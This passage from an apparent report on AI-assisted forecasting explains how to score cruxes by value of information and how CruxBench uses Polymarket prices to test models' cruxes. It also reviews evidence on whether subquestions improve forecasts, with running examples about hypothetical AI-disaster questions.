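| Weighted average | | 0.041 | 0.041 |

An order brings the forecast closer to 50%, so entropy rises, but the KL divergence is positive because the forecaster has learned something. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a scandal cuts a candidate's chance of winning from 90% to 50%. Entropy rises by 0.531 bits, and the KL divergence is 0.737 bits. In a footnote, McCaslin and colleagues treat the two measures as equal for a single answer, but that holds only on average.

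For either answer, the KL divergence exceeds the fall in entropy by

log₂((1 − P(U)) / P(U)) × (new forecast − P(U))

If the estimates are coherent, the forecast's average movement is zero, so this difference also averages to zero. In the model's unrepaired estimates, P(U) was 10% but the branches implied 13.1%, an average movement of 3.1 points. The entropy formula gives −0.056 bits and the KL formula gives +0.042, an average difference of 0.098 bits (3.17 × 0.031).

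The builder can tell from the negative figure that something is wrong, but the positive one looks normal even though part of it comes from the contradiction. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* uses a formula equivalent to the KL one and deliberately leaves contradictions in, on the grounds that a crux must be informative if thinking about it changed someone's mind about U. That may be true of a person who works through the questions in order. A model that answers in separate conversations has not revised an earlier answer, so the gap may be only noise. Suppose a model gives 10% when asked directly for P(U), but 13.1% both when told that some event happens and when told that it doesn't. The event has no bearing on U, yet the KL formula gives it 0.007 bits.

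How the builder removes the contradiction also matters a great deal. The last column below divides VOI by the total uncertainty about U.

| Treatment of the model's answers | P(U) | With an order | Without an order | VOI (bits) | Percent of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the direct P(U) | 13.1% | 25.0% | 8.0% | 0.035 | 6.3% |
| Least-squares repair, equal trust | 12.0% | 24.4% | 6.6% | 0.041 | 7.8% |
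| Discard P(U\|not-c) | 10.0% | 25.0% | 3.6% | 0.070 | 14.9% |

A crux can look more than twice as informative depending on which of the forecaster's answers the builder discards, so a fair ranking has to treat every crux the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *voivod*, a software package for these calculations, has one function for forecasters who gave P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), and another for those who also gave P(U|not-c).

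### Percent of maximum VOI

The maximum VOI is H(P(U)), so the running example's crux gets 0.041 / 0.528, or 7.8% of the maximum. This percentage is the same for any logarithm base. Rosenberg and colleagues used base 10, which would change the raw VOI from 0.041 bits to 0.012.

Dividing by the maximum matters most when P(U) is tiny. A skeptic might also give the order a 30% chance but set each of the three disaster probabilities at a hundredth of the forecaster's, so that her P(U) is 0.12%. Like the forecaster, she expects an order to double her estimate. Her VOI is 0.00036 bits, about 115 times smaller than the forecaster's, but it is 2.7% of the maximum.

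The adjustment therefore removes most, but not all, of the difference between the two people. When P(U) is very small, even doubling it leaves the skeptic almost certain that no disaster will happen. Comparing two people's rankings of their cruxes is safer than comparing their percentages.

### Value of discrimination

To calculate value of discrimination (VOD), Rosenberg and colleagues measure the disagreement between two forecasts, a and b, with KL divergence in both directions. The sum simplifies to

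D(a, b) = (a − b) × (log-odds of a − log-odds of b)

with the log-odds in base 2 if the result is to be in bits. VOD is the disagreement now minus the average disagreement after the answer. The average needs a single P(c), so they use a compromise between the two people's estimates, the geometric mean of their odds.

Suppose a more worried colleague puts the chance of the shutdown order at 60%, and the chance of a disaster at 40% if the order is issued and 10% if it isn't.

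| | Forecaster | Colleague | Disagreement (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(U) now | 12.0% | 28.0% | 0.243 |
| P(U) with an order | 24.4% | 40.0% | 0.163 |
| P(U) without an order | 6.6% | 10.0% | 0.022 |

The forecaster's odds of an order are 0.43 and the colleague's are 1.5. The geometric mean is 0.80, which corresponds to a probability of 44.5%. The expected disagreement once the answer is known is therefore 0.445 × 0.163 + 0.555 × 0.022, or 0.085 bits. Subtracting this from the current disagreement of 0.243 bits gives a VOD of 0.158 bits, a reduction of about 65%. Most of this reduction comes from the case where no order is issued, because the two have fairly similar forecasts for that case.

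VOD can also be negative. The two forecasters who both put P(U) at 13.1% disagree about whether an order has any bearing on the disaster, so their forecasts will move apart whichever way the crux resolves. The crux has a VOD of −0.069 bits, even though it is informative to one of them. Rosenberg and colleagues call such a question a "divergent crux".

They also calculated how much each camp expected the other to learn, by combining one camp's updates with the other camp's P(c). For example, weighting the forecaster's updates by the colleague's 60% raises the VOI from 0.041 to 0.060 bits. In the real data, the crux about METR finding a self-copying AI ranked eighth for the skeptics with their own P(c), but second with the concerned camp's. A crux that moves up like this is a good subject for a bet, because one side expects the other to be surprised.

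### Measures that ignore how likely the crux is

One common measure of a crux's usefulness is how much a yes would change the forecast. Another is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a yes is if the disaster happens than if it doesn't. Dai and colleagues note that different measures can rank the same questions differently.

A second event to compare with the shutdown order is "by the end of 2028 an AI system takes control of a country's armed forces". The forecaster gives this a 0.1% chance but thinks it would raise P(U) to 60%.

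| Measure | Shutdown order | Control of armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a yes | 30% | 0.1% |
| Rise in P(U) after a yes | 12.4 points | 48.0 points |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.4 | 11 |
| VOI | 0.041 bits | 0.0009 bits |
| Percent of maximum | 7.8% | 0.2% |

The armed-forces crux has a much larger update and likelihood ratio than the order, but the order has 44 times the VOI because a yes to the armed-forces crux is so unlikely.

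Rankings that ignore probability are still useful. Rosenberg and colleagues listed "red flags", the events that would worry each camp most if they happened, however unlikely. For the skeptics, one was a pair of AI disasters in which the second killed more people than the first. Such a list would help someone write an emergency plan, but VOI is better for deciding which questions to follow every month.

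### Choosing a set of cruxes

Two high-scoring cruxes may overlap, so the builder should score the second by what it adds once the answer to the first is known.

The earlier two-crux tree, for example, includes the crux about an AI system copying itself onto outside computers without permission. Its P(U) is 13.1%, so the starting uncertainty is 0.560 bits.

1. Learning only whether a shutdown order came would remove 0.035 bits, or 6.3% of the uncertainty.
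2. Learning only whether an AI system copied itself would remove 0.050 bits, or 9.0%.
3. Learning both answers would leave an average of 0.493 bits, so the pair removes 0.067 bits, or 12.0%.

The separate scores add up to 15.3%, more than the pair is worth. Once the builder has included the copying crux, the shutdown order adds only 3.0%.

A third crux is whether the leading AI countries sign a treaty with safety inspections by the end of 2030. The forecaster gives this a 50% chance, whether or not an AI system copies itself. If one does, she puts the chance of a disaster at 16% with a treaty and 39.5% without. If none does, she puts it at 4% with a treaty and 10.2% without.

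| Crux | Score alone | Added to the copying crux | Total for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown order | 6.3% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Safety treaty | 3.7% | 4.0% | 13.0% |

The treaty is the weaker crux by itself but adds more when paired with copying, because knowing about copying doesn't help predict whether there will be a treaty. A builder can keep adding whichever crux contributes most at each step. This is quick, but it can miss pairs that are useful only together. For example, if a disaster were likely only when exactly one of two 50/50 events happened, each event could have a VOI of zero even though the pair was highly informative.

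All of this requires an estimate of P(U) for each combination of answers, as in the four-crux tree by McCaslin and colleagues. Covering every combination of answers to 20 candidate cruxes would take over a million estimates, so it makes sense to shortlist cruxes individually first, then ask about combinations only within the shortlist.

Another option is to merge cruxes into one question. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that most of the very best questions combine several conditions. In the running example, "a shutdown order or copying, or both" would score 9.7%, slightly more than copying alone, while "both a shutdown order and copying" would score 7.6%. Asking the two questions separately would score 12.0%, because the answer to a merged question does not show which event happened. Merging is therefore most useful when people have time for only one question.

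### When a model supplies every number

A model can estimate in minutes every probability needed to rank cruxes, but no published study seems to have ranked individual cruxes from a model's own probabilities and then tested whether the ranking was right. Dai and colleagues did not score individual cruxes because they had no principled way to estimate P(c) and P(U|c). Instead, they used market prices to estimate the average VOI of each model's cruxes.

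The closest example is a small tournament at Manifest 2023, a forecasting conference, described in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*. Participants scored cruxes without knowing whether a person or a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 had written them, and on average they found the model's cruxes more informative. Nobody tested whether the model could have done the scoring.

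The main risk in ranking questions by VOI is that the scores are sensitive to small probabilities. The superforecaster whose answers gave the administrative crux 25% of maximum VOI had put P(U|c) at 10%. With a P(U|c) of 3%, the score would have been 4.8%, and with 1%, it would have been 0.9%. All three values of P(U|c) are plausible for an event that has never happened, but the choice among them could move the crux from the top of a list to well down it.

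A bias toward 50%, which some models have shown, also distorts the scores unevenly. If a model moved each of that superforecaster's probabilities a tenth of the way to 50%, the 25% score would fall to about 1.4%. The same bias would reduce the running example's original score much less, from 6.3% to 3.7%. Cruxes about rare events would fall in the ranking even if they belonged near the top.

Noise has the opposite effect on cruxes that don't matter. Suppose a football match is equally likely to go either way and has no bearing on an AI disaster. The probability of disaster should be 12% in both branches, but a model asked about each branch in a separate conversation might give 10% and 14%. The match would then score 0.5% of the maximum, more than any platform question scored among the superforecasters. Swapping the two answers would give the same score. VOI from coherent estimates is never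 negative, so averaging many such scores does not bring the average down to zero. Averaging the probabilities before calculating VOI helps, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

A simple precaution is to include a few irrelevant questions, like the one about the football match. If they score 0.5%, a score of 0.6% does not show that a candidate question is informative.

Models may also overestimate the value of cruxes they proposed themselves. A model that has just argued that a shutdown order would be a crucial warning sign will probably give a large update when asked for P(U|c) in the same conversation. It is unclear how common this is, but the builder can easily guard against it by having another model estimate the probabilities without telling it who proposed the crux or why.

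The top scores would be too high even without favoritism. If 100 cruxes all deserved a score of 1%, and errors typically multiplied or divided a score by 2.7, the highest score would usually be about 12%, purely by luck. The estimates that put a crux on the shortlist are therefore not a fair measure of how good it is, so the builder should collect new estimates for the shortlisted cruxes and report only the new scores.

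### Testing whether the ranking is stable

People's rankings can change substantially when they answer again. The superforecasters in the tree study spent about a minute on each of 75 questions, then returned to 13 of them for about 20 minutes each. For the 2030 questions, McCaslin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.03 between the two sets of VOI scores. Every superforecaster gave the crux about deep learning revenue a score of zero the first time, but it ranked second in the longer survey. The person who gave the administrative crux 25% in the longer survey had first given it 1.8%. New events and changes to the wording of a few questions caused some of the instability.

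The correlation was much higher, at 0.99, for the questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, probably in large part because one person's score for the million-deaths crux was extremely high both times. For most of the other questions in that group, the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.4.

A builder can measure this kind of instability in a model by resampling:

1. Collect several complete sets of estimates for each crux, repair each set and calculate its percentage of maximum VOI.
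2. For each crux, draw the same number of scores at random from its own list, allowing repeats, and average them.
3. Rank the cruxes by these averages.
4. Repeat the draw and the ranking 1,000 times, and count how often each crux beats each of the others.

Suppose five sets of estimates give the shutdown order scores of 2%, 4%, 7%, 9% and 17%, and give another crux 5%, 6%, 6%, 7% and 7%. The order has the higher average, 7.8% against 6.2%, but two of its five scores are lower than any of the other crux's. If the builder has time for only one question, the crux with the steadier scores is a reasonable choice.

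Rosenberg and colleagues applied the same method to people, redrawing groups of 11 participants from each camp. The concerned camp's best question, about explosive economic growth, beat almost every other question in all the draws. The skeptics' best question beat each of the others in about 75% of draws, and most of the ranking below it was noise.

In the tree study, resampling changed which crux looked best. Among the superforecasters, the million-deaths crux had the highest average score but beat the other later questions only 67% of the time. The crux about developers shutting down a power-seeking AI averaged a quarter as much but won 87% of its comparisons. Its score depended less on one person.

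Resampling a single model's answers detects only errors that vary from one answer to the next. If the model always puts P(U|c) ten times too high, the ranking will look stable. A builder should therefore repeat the ranking with other models and check whether doubling or halving the smallest probabilities changes the order.

### Information and decisions

A crux can be informative about U without helping anyone decide what to do. Statisticians and economists also use "value of information" for a different quantity, the expected improvement in a decision. The software package *voi* calculates such values, including the expected value of perfect information.

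Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion, and a government is considering a safety program that would halve its probability, whether or not a shutdown order comes. If P(U) is 12.0%, the program would prevent an expected $6.0 billion in damage. That figure rises to $12.2 billion if the order comes and falls to $3.3 billion if it doesn't.

| Cost of the program | Decision now | Decision after an order | Decision if no order comes | Value of waiting for the answer |
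|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Buy | Buy | Buy | $0 |
| $8 billion | Don't buy | Buy | Don't buy | $1.3 billion |
| $15 billion | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy | $0 |

If the program costs $8 billion, there is a 30% chance that the answer will lead the government to buy a program worth $4.2 billion more than it costs, so the expected value of the answer is about $1.3 billion. At the other two costs, the answer doesn't change the government's decision. The crux scores 7.8% of maximum VOI at all three costs.

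The table assumes that waiting does no harm and that the program will work just as well later. If the government must decide before the end of 2028, the answer may come too late to be useful. VOI does not depend on when a question resolves, which is a serious limitation when the highest-scoring cruxes resolve in 2070.

Conversely, a question can matter for the decision while revealing little about U. If the government is unlikely to buy the safety program, learning whether it passes an independent trial might barely change the forecast, but the result could settle whether the government should buy it. A builder who wants a tree to guide policy should therefore ask what someone would do differently after a yes or a no on each high-ranking crux, and add questions about whether the available policies work.

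## Testing whether proposed cruxes move real forecasts

Ranking cruxes by VOI depends on estimated probabilities, which often come from the same people or models that propose the cruxes. Prediction markets offer an outside check. If a crux matters, the market price of U should move when the crux's answer becomes known. Dai and colleagues built CruxBench, a benchmark that scores models' cruxes by how far the price moves.

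### How the benchmark works

On Polymarket, traders buy and sell bets on yes/no questions. If a bet that pays $1 for a yes costs 24 cents, the price implies a probability of about 24%. Dai and colleagues treated each market question as an ultimate question and proceeded in four steps.

1. **Select the questions.** They started with 108,101 markets and kept 293 that had resolved. They removed sports, cryptocurrency and weather, along with markets that had little trading or lasted less than 60 days. For each question they picked a window of up to 30 days at random, all after 1 September 2025, and dropped windows in which the outcome already looked nearly certain.
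2. **Propose a crux.** A model read the question and up to ten news articles from before the window, without web access. It then wrote one crux that would resolve within the window.
3. **Resolve it.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the news for the answer and the time it became public. Claude Sonnet 5 then checked the times and gave the same one to every crux that the same event had settled.
4. **Score it.** The researchers averaged the price of U over the 24 hours before that time and the 24 hours after it. The score is the KL divergence between the two averages.

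A crux that the resolver could not settle scored zero, so a model gained nothing by being vague. Unresolvable cruxes were rarely the main problem. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model tested, wrote resolvable cruxes 93.9% of the time, compared with 91.5% for GPT-5.4. In a sample of 50 unresolved cruxes, half depended on data that the resolver couldn't get. Others were easy to confirm but hard to rule out, such as whether at least two women would appear on *Time* covers during the window.

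People checked about 20 cruxes from each model and agreed with the resolver on both the answer and the date for 92.6% of them.

Polymarket's listed price is the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, so it can change even when nobody trades. To reduce this noise, Dai and colleagues gave a price full weight only if traders had exchanged at least $1,000 within 12 hours of it. If only $250 had changed hands, the adjusted price moved a quarter of the way to the listed price, so a jump from 24% to 44% would count as a rise to 29% in the first hour.

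### Estimating VOI from one branch

Suppose Polymarket had a market on the disaster in the running example, and traders shared the forecaster's repaired estimates. The price would rise from 12.0% to 24.4% after a shutdown order, a change that scores 0.085 bits, or fall to 6.6% without one, which scores 0.023 bits. Nobody could calculate the crux's VOI of 0.041 bits from this market alone, because only one of those later prices would ever appear and the market would not include the probability of an order.

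Averaging solves this problem. In 1,000 similar cases, about 300 would score 0.085 bits and about 700 would score 0.023 bits, so the mean score would equal the VOI. Real questions differ, but each score still equals its crux's VOI on average, so the mean score over many questions estimates the mean VOI of a model's cruxes. Dai and colleagues therefore report a VOI for each model rather than each crux.

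This works only if prices behave like coherent probabilities, with no predictable drift up or down. Dai and colleagues tested for drift in 2,088 price changes around the models' cruxes. They sorted the changes into ten groups by starting price, and in every group the average price afterward was within one point of the average before.

Prices can pass that test and still be biased. If traders pulled every probability a tenth of the way toward 50%, the price movements in the running example would still average zero, but the VOI would drop from 0.041 bits to 0.027. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found this kind of compression in political markets on both Polymarket and Kalshi, another prediction market. CruxBench leaves out sports and cryptocurrency, so it probably has many political questions, and its scores may therefore be too low. The bias affects every model's scores, so it matters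 less for comparing models.

### How the models scored

The table gives two estimates of VOI. The main score uses KL divergence, and the last column uses the fall in entropy. "Random moment" is the average score over all hours in a window, and "best moment" is the highest score at any hour.

| Cruxes from | Score (bits) | 95% interval | Average price movement (points) | Fall in entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
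| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.009 to 0.023 | 2.7 | 0.017 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.014 | 0.007 to 0.020 | 2.4 | 0.011 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 0.007 to 0.019 | 2.3 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.012 | 0.003 to 0.020 | 2.0 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.012 | 0.005 to 0.018 | 2.1 | 0.007 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.016 | 1.9 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 | 0.005 to 0.015 | 1.9 | 0.010 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.013 | 1.9 | 0.011 |
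| Random moment | 0.007 | 0.006 to 0.009 | 1.9 | 0.009 |
| Best moment in hindsight | 0.129 | 0.100 to 0.157 | 13.1 | 0.199 |

For a question that starts at 50%, a score of 0.016 bits corresponds to a move to about 57%. The score for a random moment corresponds to a move to 55%, and the score for the best moment corresponds to a move to 71%.

Opus's cruxes therefore coincided with somewhat more movement than randomly chosen times did, but scored only about an eighth as high as the best moment. No model could match the best moment's score, because the largest movement in a month often comes from a surprise or from noise. How close a perfect forecaster could get is unknown.

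Only Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.4 beat the random moment by a statistically significant margin, and this evidence is fairly weak. Dai and colleagues tested each of the eight models separately without correcting for the number of tests. A simple correction would lower the significance threshold from 5% to about 0.6%. Gemini and GPT-5.4 would then fail, since their p-values were between 1% and 5%. Opus might still pass, since its p-value was below 1%. The models' intervals also overlap, even those for Opus and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the highest and lowest scorers.

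The entropy column is another reason for caution. Entropy and KL divergence, which the main score uses, estimate the same quantity, so they should agree with enough questions. With 293 questions, switching to entropy drops GPT-5.4 from third place to sixth and raises GPT-3.5 Turbo from last to fourth, and no model significantly beats the random moment. Dai and colleagues prefer KL divergence because it is usually less noisy when prices move only a little. In their simulations, it had the lower variance in 78 of 121 settings. That is a good reason to trust the main score more, but the order of the middle models could easily change with a new set of questions.

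More capable models generally scored higher, though their exact order is less clear. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. They also rose with the models' accuracy in forecasting the same ultimate questions. With only eight models, a standard calculation puts the 95% interval for the 0.90 correlation at roughly 0.53 to 0.98. Some of the stronger models' advantage could also come from more recent training data, since GPT-3.5 Turbo's knowledge ends in 2021. But recency doesn't explain everything, because Gemini came second with a cutoff seven months earlier than Opus's.

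### The Louvre jewels

In October 2025, thieves stole crown jewels from the Louvre in Paris. One of the ultimate questions was whether any of the jewels would be returned by 31 December. Opus generated a question about whether French police would publicly identify or arrest a suspect by 15 November. DeepSeek generated one about whether a suspect would be both arrested and charged by the same date.

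Police arrested two men on 25 October, and the price rose from about 24% to 43%. Opus's crux scored 0.135 bits. Prosecutors announced preliminary charges the following Wednesday, as DW reported, but traders had already reacted to the arrests. DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits, although its wording was almost identical to that of Opus's crux.

Dai and colleagues conclude that a good crux needs the right resolution criteria as well as the right event. That is useful for deciding which announcement to watch, but DeepSeek's crux would not necessarily make a worse node in a tree. A forecaster who went away on 21 October and learned only the answer to one crux on her return would learn at least as much from DeepSeek's "arrested and charged" as from "identified or arrested". DeepSeek's crux scored poorly because the benchmark measures only the last step of the price's reaction, and most of the news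 had come out earlier.

The running example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose press leaks make a shutdown order 90% likely the day before the government issues it. The market price of the disaster would already have risen from 12.0% to 22.6%. The order would then move it only to 24.4%, so the score would be 0.001 bits instead of 0.085. CruxBench thus measures VOI just before the answer arrives, while someone building a tree wants the VOI as of today.

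Most of the cruxes (64.2%) resolved no simply because their deadline passed, which gives forecasters little new information on the day. If no shutdown order comes by the end of 2028, for example, they will already have lowered their estimates gradually over the preceding months. Models therefore do better by proposing sudden events that are likely to happen than by proposing events whose absence would be informative. But a higher share of yes resolutions doesn't guarantee a higher score. About 40% of Llama 3.3 70B's resolved cruxes came out yes, compared with about 35% of Opus's, yet Llama scored much lower.

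Timing is also hard to pin down. Dai and colleagues date the announcement of the arrests to 25 October. AP's *2 suspects arrested in heist at Louvre* (2025) reports that investigators made the arrests that Saturday evening. Berthelot's *Suspects in Louvre heist in custody after week-long manhunt* (2025) reports that the prosecutor confirmed them on Sunday morning, after a newspaper had broken the story. The benchmark still detected the price rise. But if a timestamp is twelve hours off, half the prices in one of the two averages fall on the wrong side of the news. A 19-point rise then looks like about 9.5 points, which cuts the score to roughly a quarter.

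Despite the arrests, the eight stolen pieces of jewelry were still missing in February 2026, according to Crellin (2026), in *Louvre to fully restore Empress Eugenie's crown after heist*. Following the market from 24% to 43% would have worsened a forecaster's Brier score on this question from 0.058 to 0.185. This doesn't prove that traders overreacted, since an event with a 43% chance happens less than half the time. But a score that uses only price movements can't distinguish an overreaction from useful information. The market was small, with 806 traders and about $147,000 in volume, according to Struct's *Will any of the stolen Louvre jewels be returned by December 31*.

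### What else the price reflects

VOI measures the effect of learning a crux's answer, but traders respond to everything they learn at the time. For example, one ultimate question was whether NewJeans, a Korean pop group in a contract dispute with its label, ADOR, would perform again in 2025. On 12 November, an announcement that the group would return raised the price sharply. Four of the eight models had written cruxes that the announcement resolved, and each of these cruxes scored 0.502 bits.

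One of the four questions, from Llama 3.3 70B, was only whether the group or its members would make a public statement about their plans for 2025, and almost any statement would have counted. If a statement was 95% likely, learning only that one had been made could raise a price of 50% to at most 52.6%, which is worth 0.002 bits. The remaining 0.5 bits came from what the announcement said. A model could exploit this by proposing a question about whether anyone will announce anything important about U.

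The same event shows how much one question can affect a model's average. Averaged over 293 questions, 0.502 bits adds 0.0017 to a model's score, about an eighth of GPT-5.4's total. Gemini's crux missed the announcement because it required a specific activity, such as a music release or a live performance. Without this question, the gap between the two models would be noticeably wider.

Unrelated news on the same day also counts toward the score. Random noise does too, because movements in opposite directions don't cancel. Comparing the models' scores with the score for a random moment removes part of this effect, but not the extra movement from several related stories breaking together. The assumption that the crux caused the price change is therefore the weakest part of the method, as Dai and colleagues partly acknowledge.

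A shorter window would include less unrelated news, but it could miss part of the reaction. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) compared live Kalshi prices with the state of play during games. After each development, prices moved in the right direction but at first by the wrong amount, and later trading corrected them. When Dai and colleagues varied their window from one hour to 48, the ranking of models stayed fairly stable except for the shortest windows.

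### Whether the answers help forecasters

As a separate check, Dai and colleagues had three smaller models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini) forecast the ultimate questions. Each model made its forecasts as of the start of the window, using the same news articles, then forecast again after being told one crux and its outcome.

With Opus's cruxes, the forecasters' average Brier score fell from 0.198 to 0.176, an improvement of about 11%. The chance that they gave a higher probability to a question that resolved yes than to one that resolved no also rose, from 69% to 73%.

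The forecasters had information that nobody could have had on 21 October, namely that police would arrest two men four days later. Dai and colleagues allowed this leak on purpose, to measure how much the answer to a crux helps someone who has it. The result doesn't show that proposing a crux improves a forecast before its answer is known. The test is closer to how people use a tree, since they wait for an answer and then update. But by then they would also have read a month of other news, so the answer would probably help them less.

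The study also didn't compare cruxes with other facts from the same month. Cruxes from all eight models improved the Brier score, including those from models that did no better than random timing. This is probably because many of the answers amount to "this had not happened by 20 November", and when a question has a deadline, a month without the event is a reason to lower the forecast. Giving the forecasters a random fact from the same month and comparing the gains would show how much of the improvement depends on a well-chosen crux.

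Models with higher VOI scores tended to help forecasters more. The correlation was 0.65 for improvement in the Brier score and 0.68 for improvement in telling outcomes apart, but with eight models neither is significant by a standard two-sided test. GPT-5.4 was an exception, because its cruxes improved the Brier score only slightly and did not help forecasters tell outcomes apart. Many of its highest-scoring cruxes were about announcements or stated intentions, such as whether NewJeans and its label would say they had begun talks. Dai and colleagues suggest that such events can move a market while providing weaker evidence about the eventual outcome.

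The forecasters' own limits may have reduced the gains. They had to estimate P(U|c), a conditional probability. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in Forecasting Research Institute tests about a year earlier. Even with the leaked answers, the forecasters were far less accurate than Polymarket, whose median price had a Brier score of 0.116 on these questions. However, that median may include prices from after the window opened.

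Dai and colleagues also compared the cruxes directly with the final outcomes, without using market prices. When U resolved yes, 32.4% of the cruxes had resolved yes, compared with 29.5% when U resolved no. The difference of 3.0 points is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The three strongest models had more encouraging differences of between 11 and 12 points, though none was significant by itself.

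This comparison understates how informative the cruxes were, because it counts every yes as a sign that U will happen. Opus's crux about NewJeans was whether the group would appeal a court ruling in the label's favor. A yes would have meant that the dispute was continuing and a performance was less likely. When a yes makes U more likely for some cruxes in a set and less likely for others, the effects cancel, even if a forecaster could learn a great deal from each crux.

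### How similar the models' cruxes were

The models often proposed similar cruxes. The average cosine similarity between two models' cruxes for the same question was about 0.75. In the Louvre case, five of the eight models proposed questions about an arrest, and their wordings scored exactly the same.

Some of this similarity comes from the format. The embeddings covered the resolution criteria as well as the question, and the prompt required every model to include the window's start date and stay on the same subject. Each model wrote only one crux per question, so it isn't clear whether asking eight models gives more variety than asking one model eight times.

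Models that named the same event often disagreed about how to judge it. Even among very similar cruxes, only 68% of pairs relied on the same kind of source, such as official statistics or news reports. Thresholds and deadlines also differed, so a builder can't treat an event as covered just because several models named it. It makes more sense to compare several wordings of the event they agree on. For the running example, these might be "a regulator opens an investigation", "a government orders a shutdown" and "a court upholds the order". The investigation would come first and might provide most of the new information.

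### How far the results apply to a tree

The eight models tested are no longer the newest, and there seem to be no published CruxBench scores for newer ones. AI forecasting has improved quickly since then. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Since crux scores rose with general ability among the eight models, newer models may well do better. Testing them fairly will require new questions, because they may have learned the outcomes of the old questions from their training data. Dai and colleagues suggest running the benchmark live, with questions that are still open.

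CruxBench also tests only a small part of what building a tree requires. Each model proposed one crux for one window, so the scores don't measure whether several cruxes overlap or whether a model can estimate the probabilities between them. The ultimate questions had all resolved by March 2026. The benchmark also leaves out very unlikely events, because the researchers dropped any window in which the price stayed below 10% throughout. That rule would have kept the running example, at 12.0%, but excluded human extinction, which superforecasters in the tree study put at 0.25%.

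The design already allows several windows per question, although Dai and colleagues used only one. For a year-long market, a model could propose a crux each month after seeing the earlier answers, and the researchers could then measure how much each new answer adds to the last.

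## Checking whether subquestions improve the forecast

The forecasters in CruxBench did better after learning how a crux had resolved. But while the cruxes are still open, a builder has only forecasts of them, and deriving P(U) from those forecasts may or may not be more accurate than asking for P(U) directly.

A model can use subquestions as research prompts or as factors in a calculation. Research prompts guide what the model looks into before it makes one overall judgment. In the running example, it might read about how regulators have treated faulty AI systems, put the chance of a shutdown order at 30%, and then choose whatever P(U) seems right. When subquestions are factors, their probabilities determine the forecast. Once the model has given 30%, 25% and 8%, P(U) is 13.1% and the model can't change it.

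A conditional question tree uses its cruxes as factors, but most of the experiments tested research prompts.

### Subquestions as research prompts

Bosse and colleagues ran the most direct test, on 500 questions drawn at random from the 1,499 their pipeline had produced. For each question, an agent wrote three to five subquestions, which it was told to make distinct, uncertain and understandable without knowing the main question. GPT-5 researched and forecast each subquestion. Gemini 3 Pro then read these forecasts, the research behind them and the research on the main question, and gave a single probability for the main question. It was told not to anchor too much on the subquestion forecasts.

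The Brier score was 0.141 without subquestions and 0.132 with them, an improvement of about 6%. When the researchers resampled the questions 10,000 times, the forecasts with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of the samples. The paper calls the improvement significant, but 94.4% corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.11, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The experiment also can't show that the subquestions caused the gain. With subquestions, Gemini could draw on four to six rounds of research instead of one, and the extra research might explain the whole improvement. GPT-5 also did the additional research about two days after the main research, so it may have found newer information, though two days probably matter little for questions that could run until the end of December. A fair control would have put the same effort into the main question alone, but the experiment didn't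 have one.

Another reason for doubt is that the gain in Brier score came from better calibration, which is how closely the probabilities match the actual frequencies. With subquestions, the calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008. The score also depends on refinement, which is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and this worsened from 0.091 to 0.083 (higher is better). If the subquestions had uncovered causes that the direct forecast missed, refinement should have improved.

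A correction that takes much less work might achieve something similar. On the full question set, every model's average forecast was at least 37%, but only 29% of the questions resolved yes. Lowering every forecast by eight points would have improved the Brier score by roughly 0.006 without any research.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* includes the equal-effort control that this experiment lacked, but for a different kind of related question. Its system wrote roughly six variants of each question, such as the opposite event or a higher threshold, and forecast them all. A trained model then read the reasoning behind these forecasts and revised them. In the control, the model instead read ten separate forecasts of the original question.

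| Basis for the final forecast | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Variants of the question, with reasoning | 9.3% |
| Ten forecasts of the same question, with reasoning | 8.9% |
| Plain average of ten forecasts of the same question | 6.6% |
| Variants of the question, without reasoning | 2.7% |

The top result is not significantly better than the second (p = 0.78) or the third (p = 0.21). Most of the gain therefore seems to come from running the forecaster more times, not from asking related questions. The last row suggests that the evidence gathered for a related question helps much more than the probability forecast for that question. Cruxes are about different events, so they might do better than these variants. But the 6% gain from subquestions is about the same as the gain from plain averaging here, although the two studies used different models and questions.

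### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI forecasting systems, or bots, compete on live questions. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best?* compares bots' scores in the spring 2026 tournament with their makers' answers to a survey. Bots that researched subquestions scored somewhat higher, with a correlation of 0.24 across 41 bots, but the result was not significant (p = 0.13). Using explicit scenarios had a correlation of −0.10 with score. None of the 33 features in the survey had a significant correlation with score after correction for multiple tests.

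This null result is weak. With 41 bots, the true correlation for subquestions could be from about −0.07 to 0.51. Only prize winners had to answer the survey, so the sample isn't typical. Bots that research subquestions may also do more research generally. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in the fall 2025 tournament, the number of research providers a bot used correlated at 0.42 with its score.

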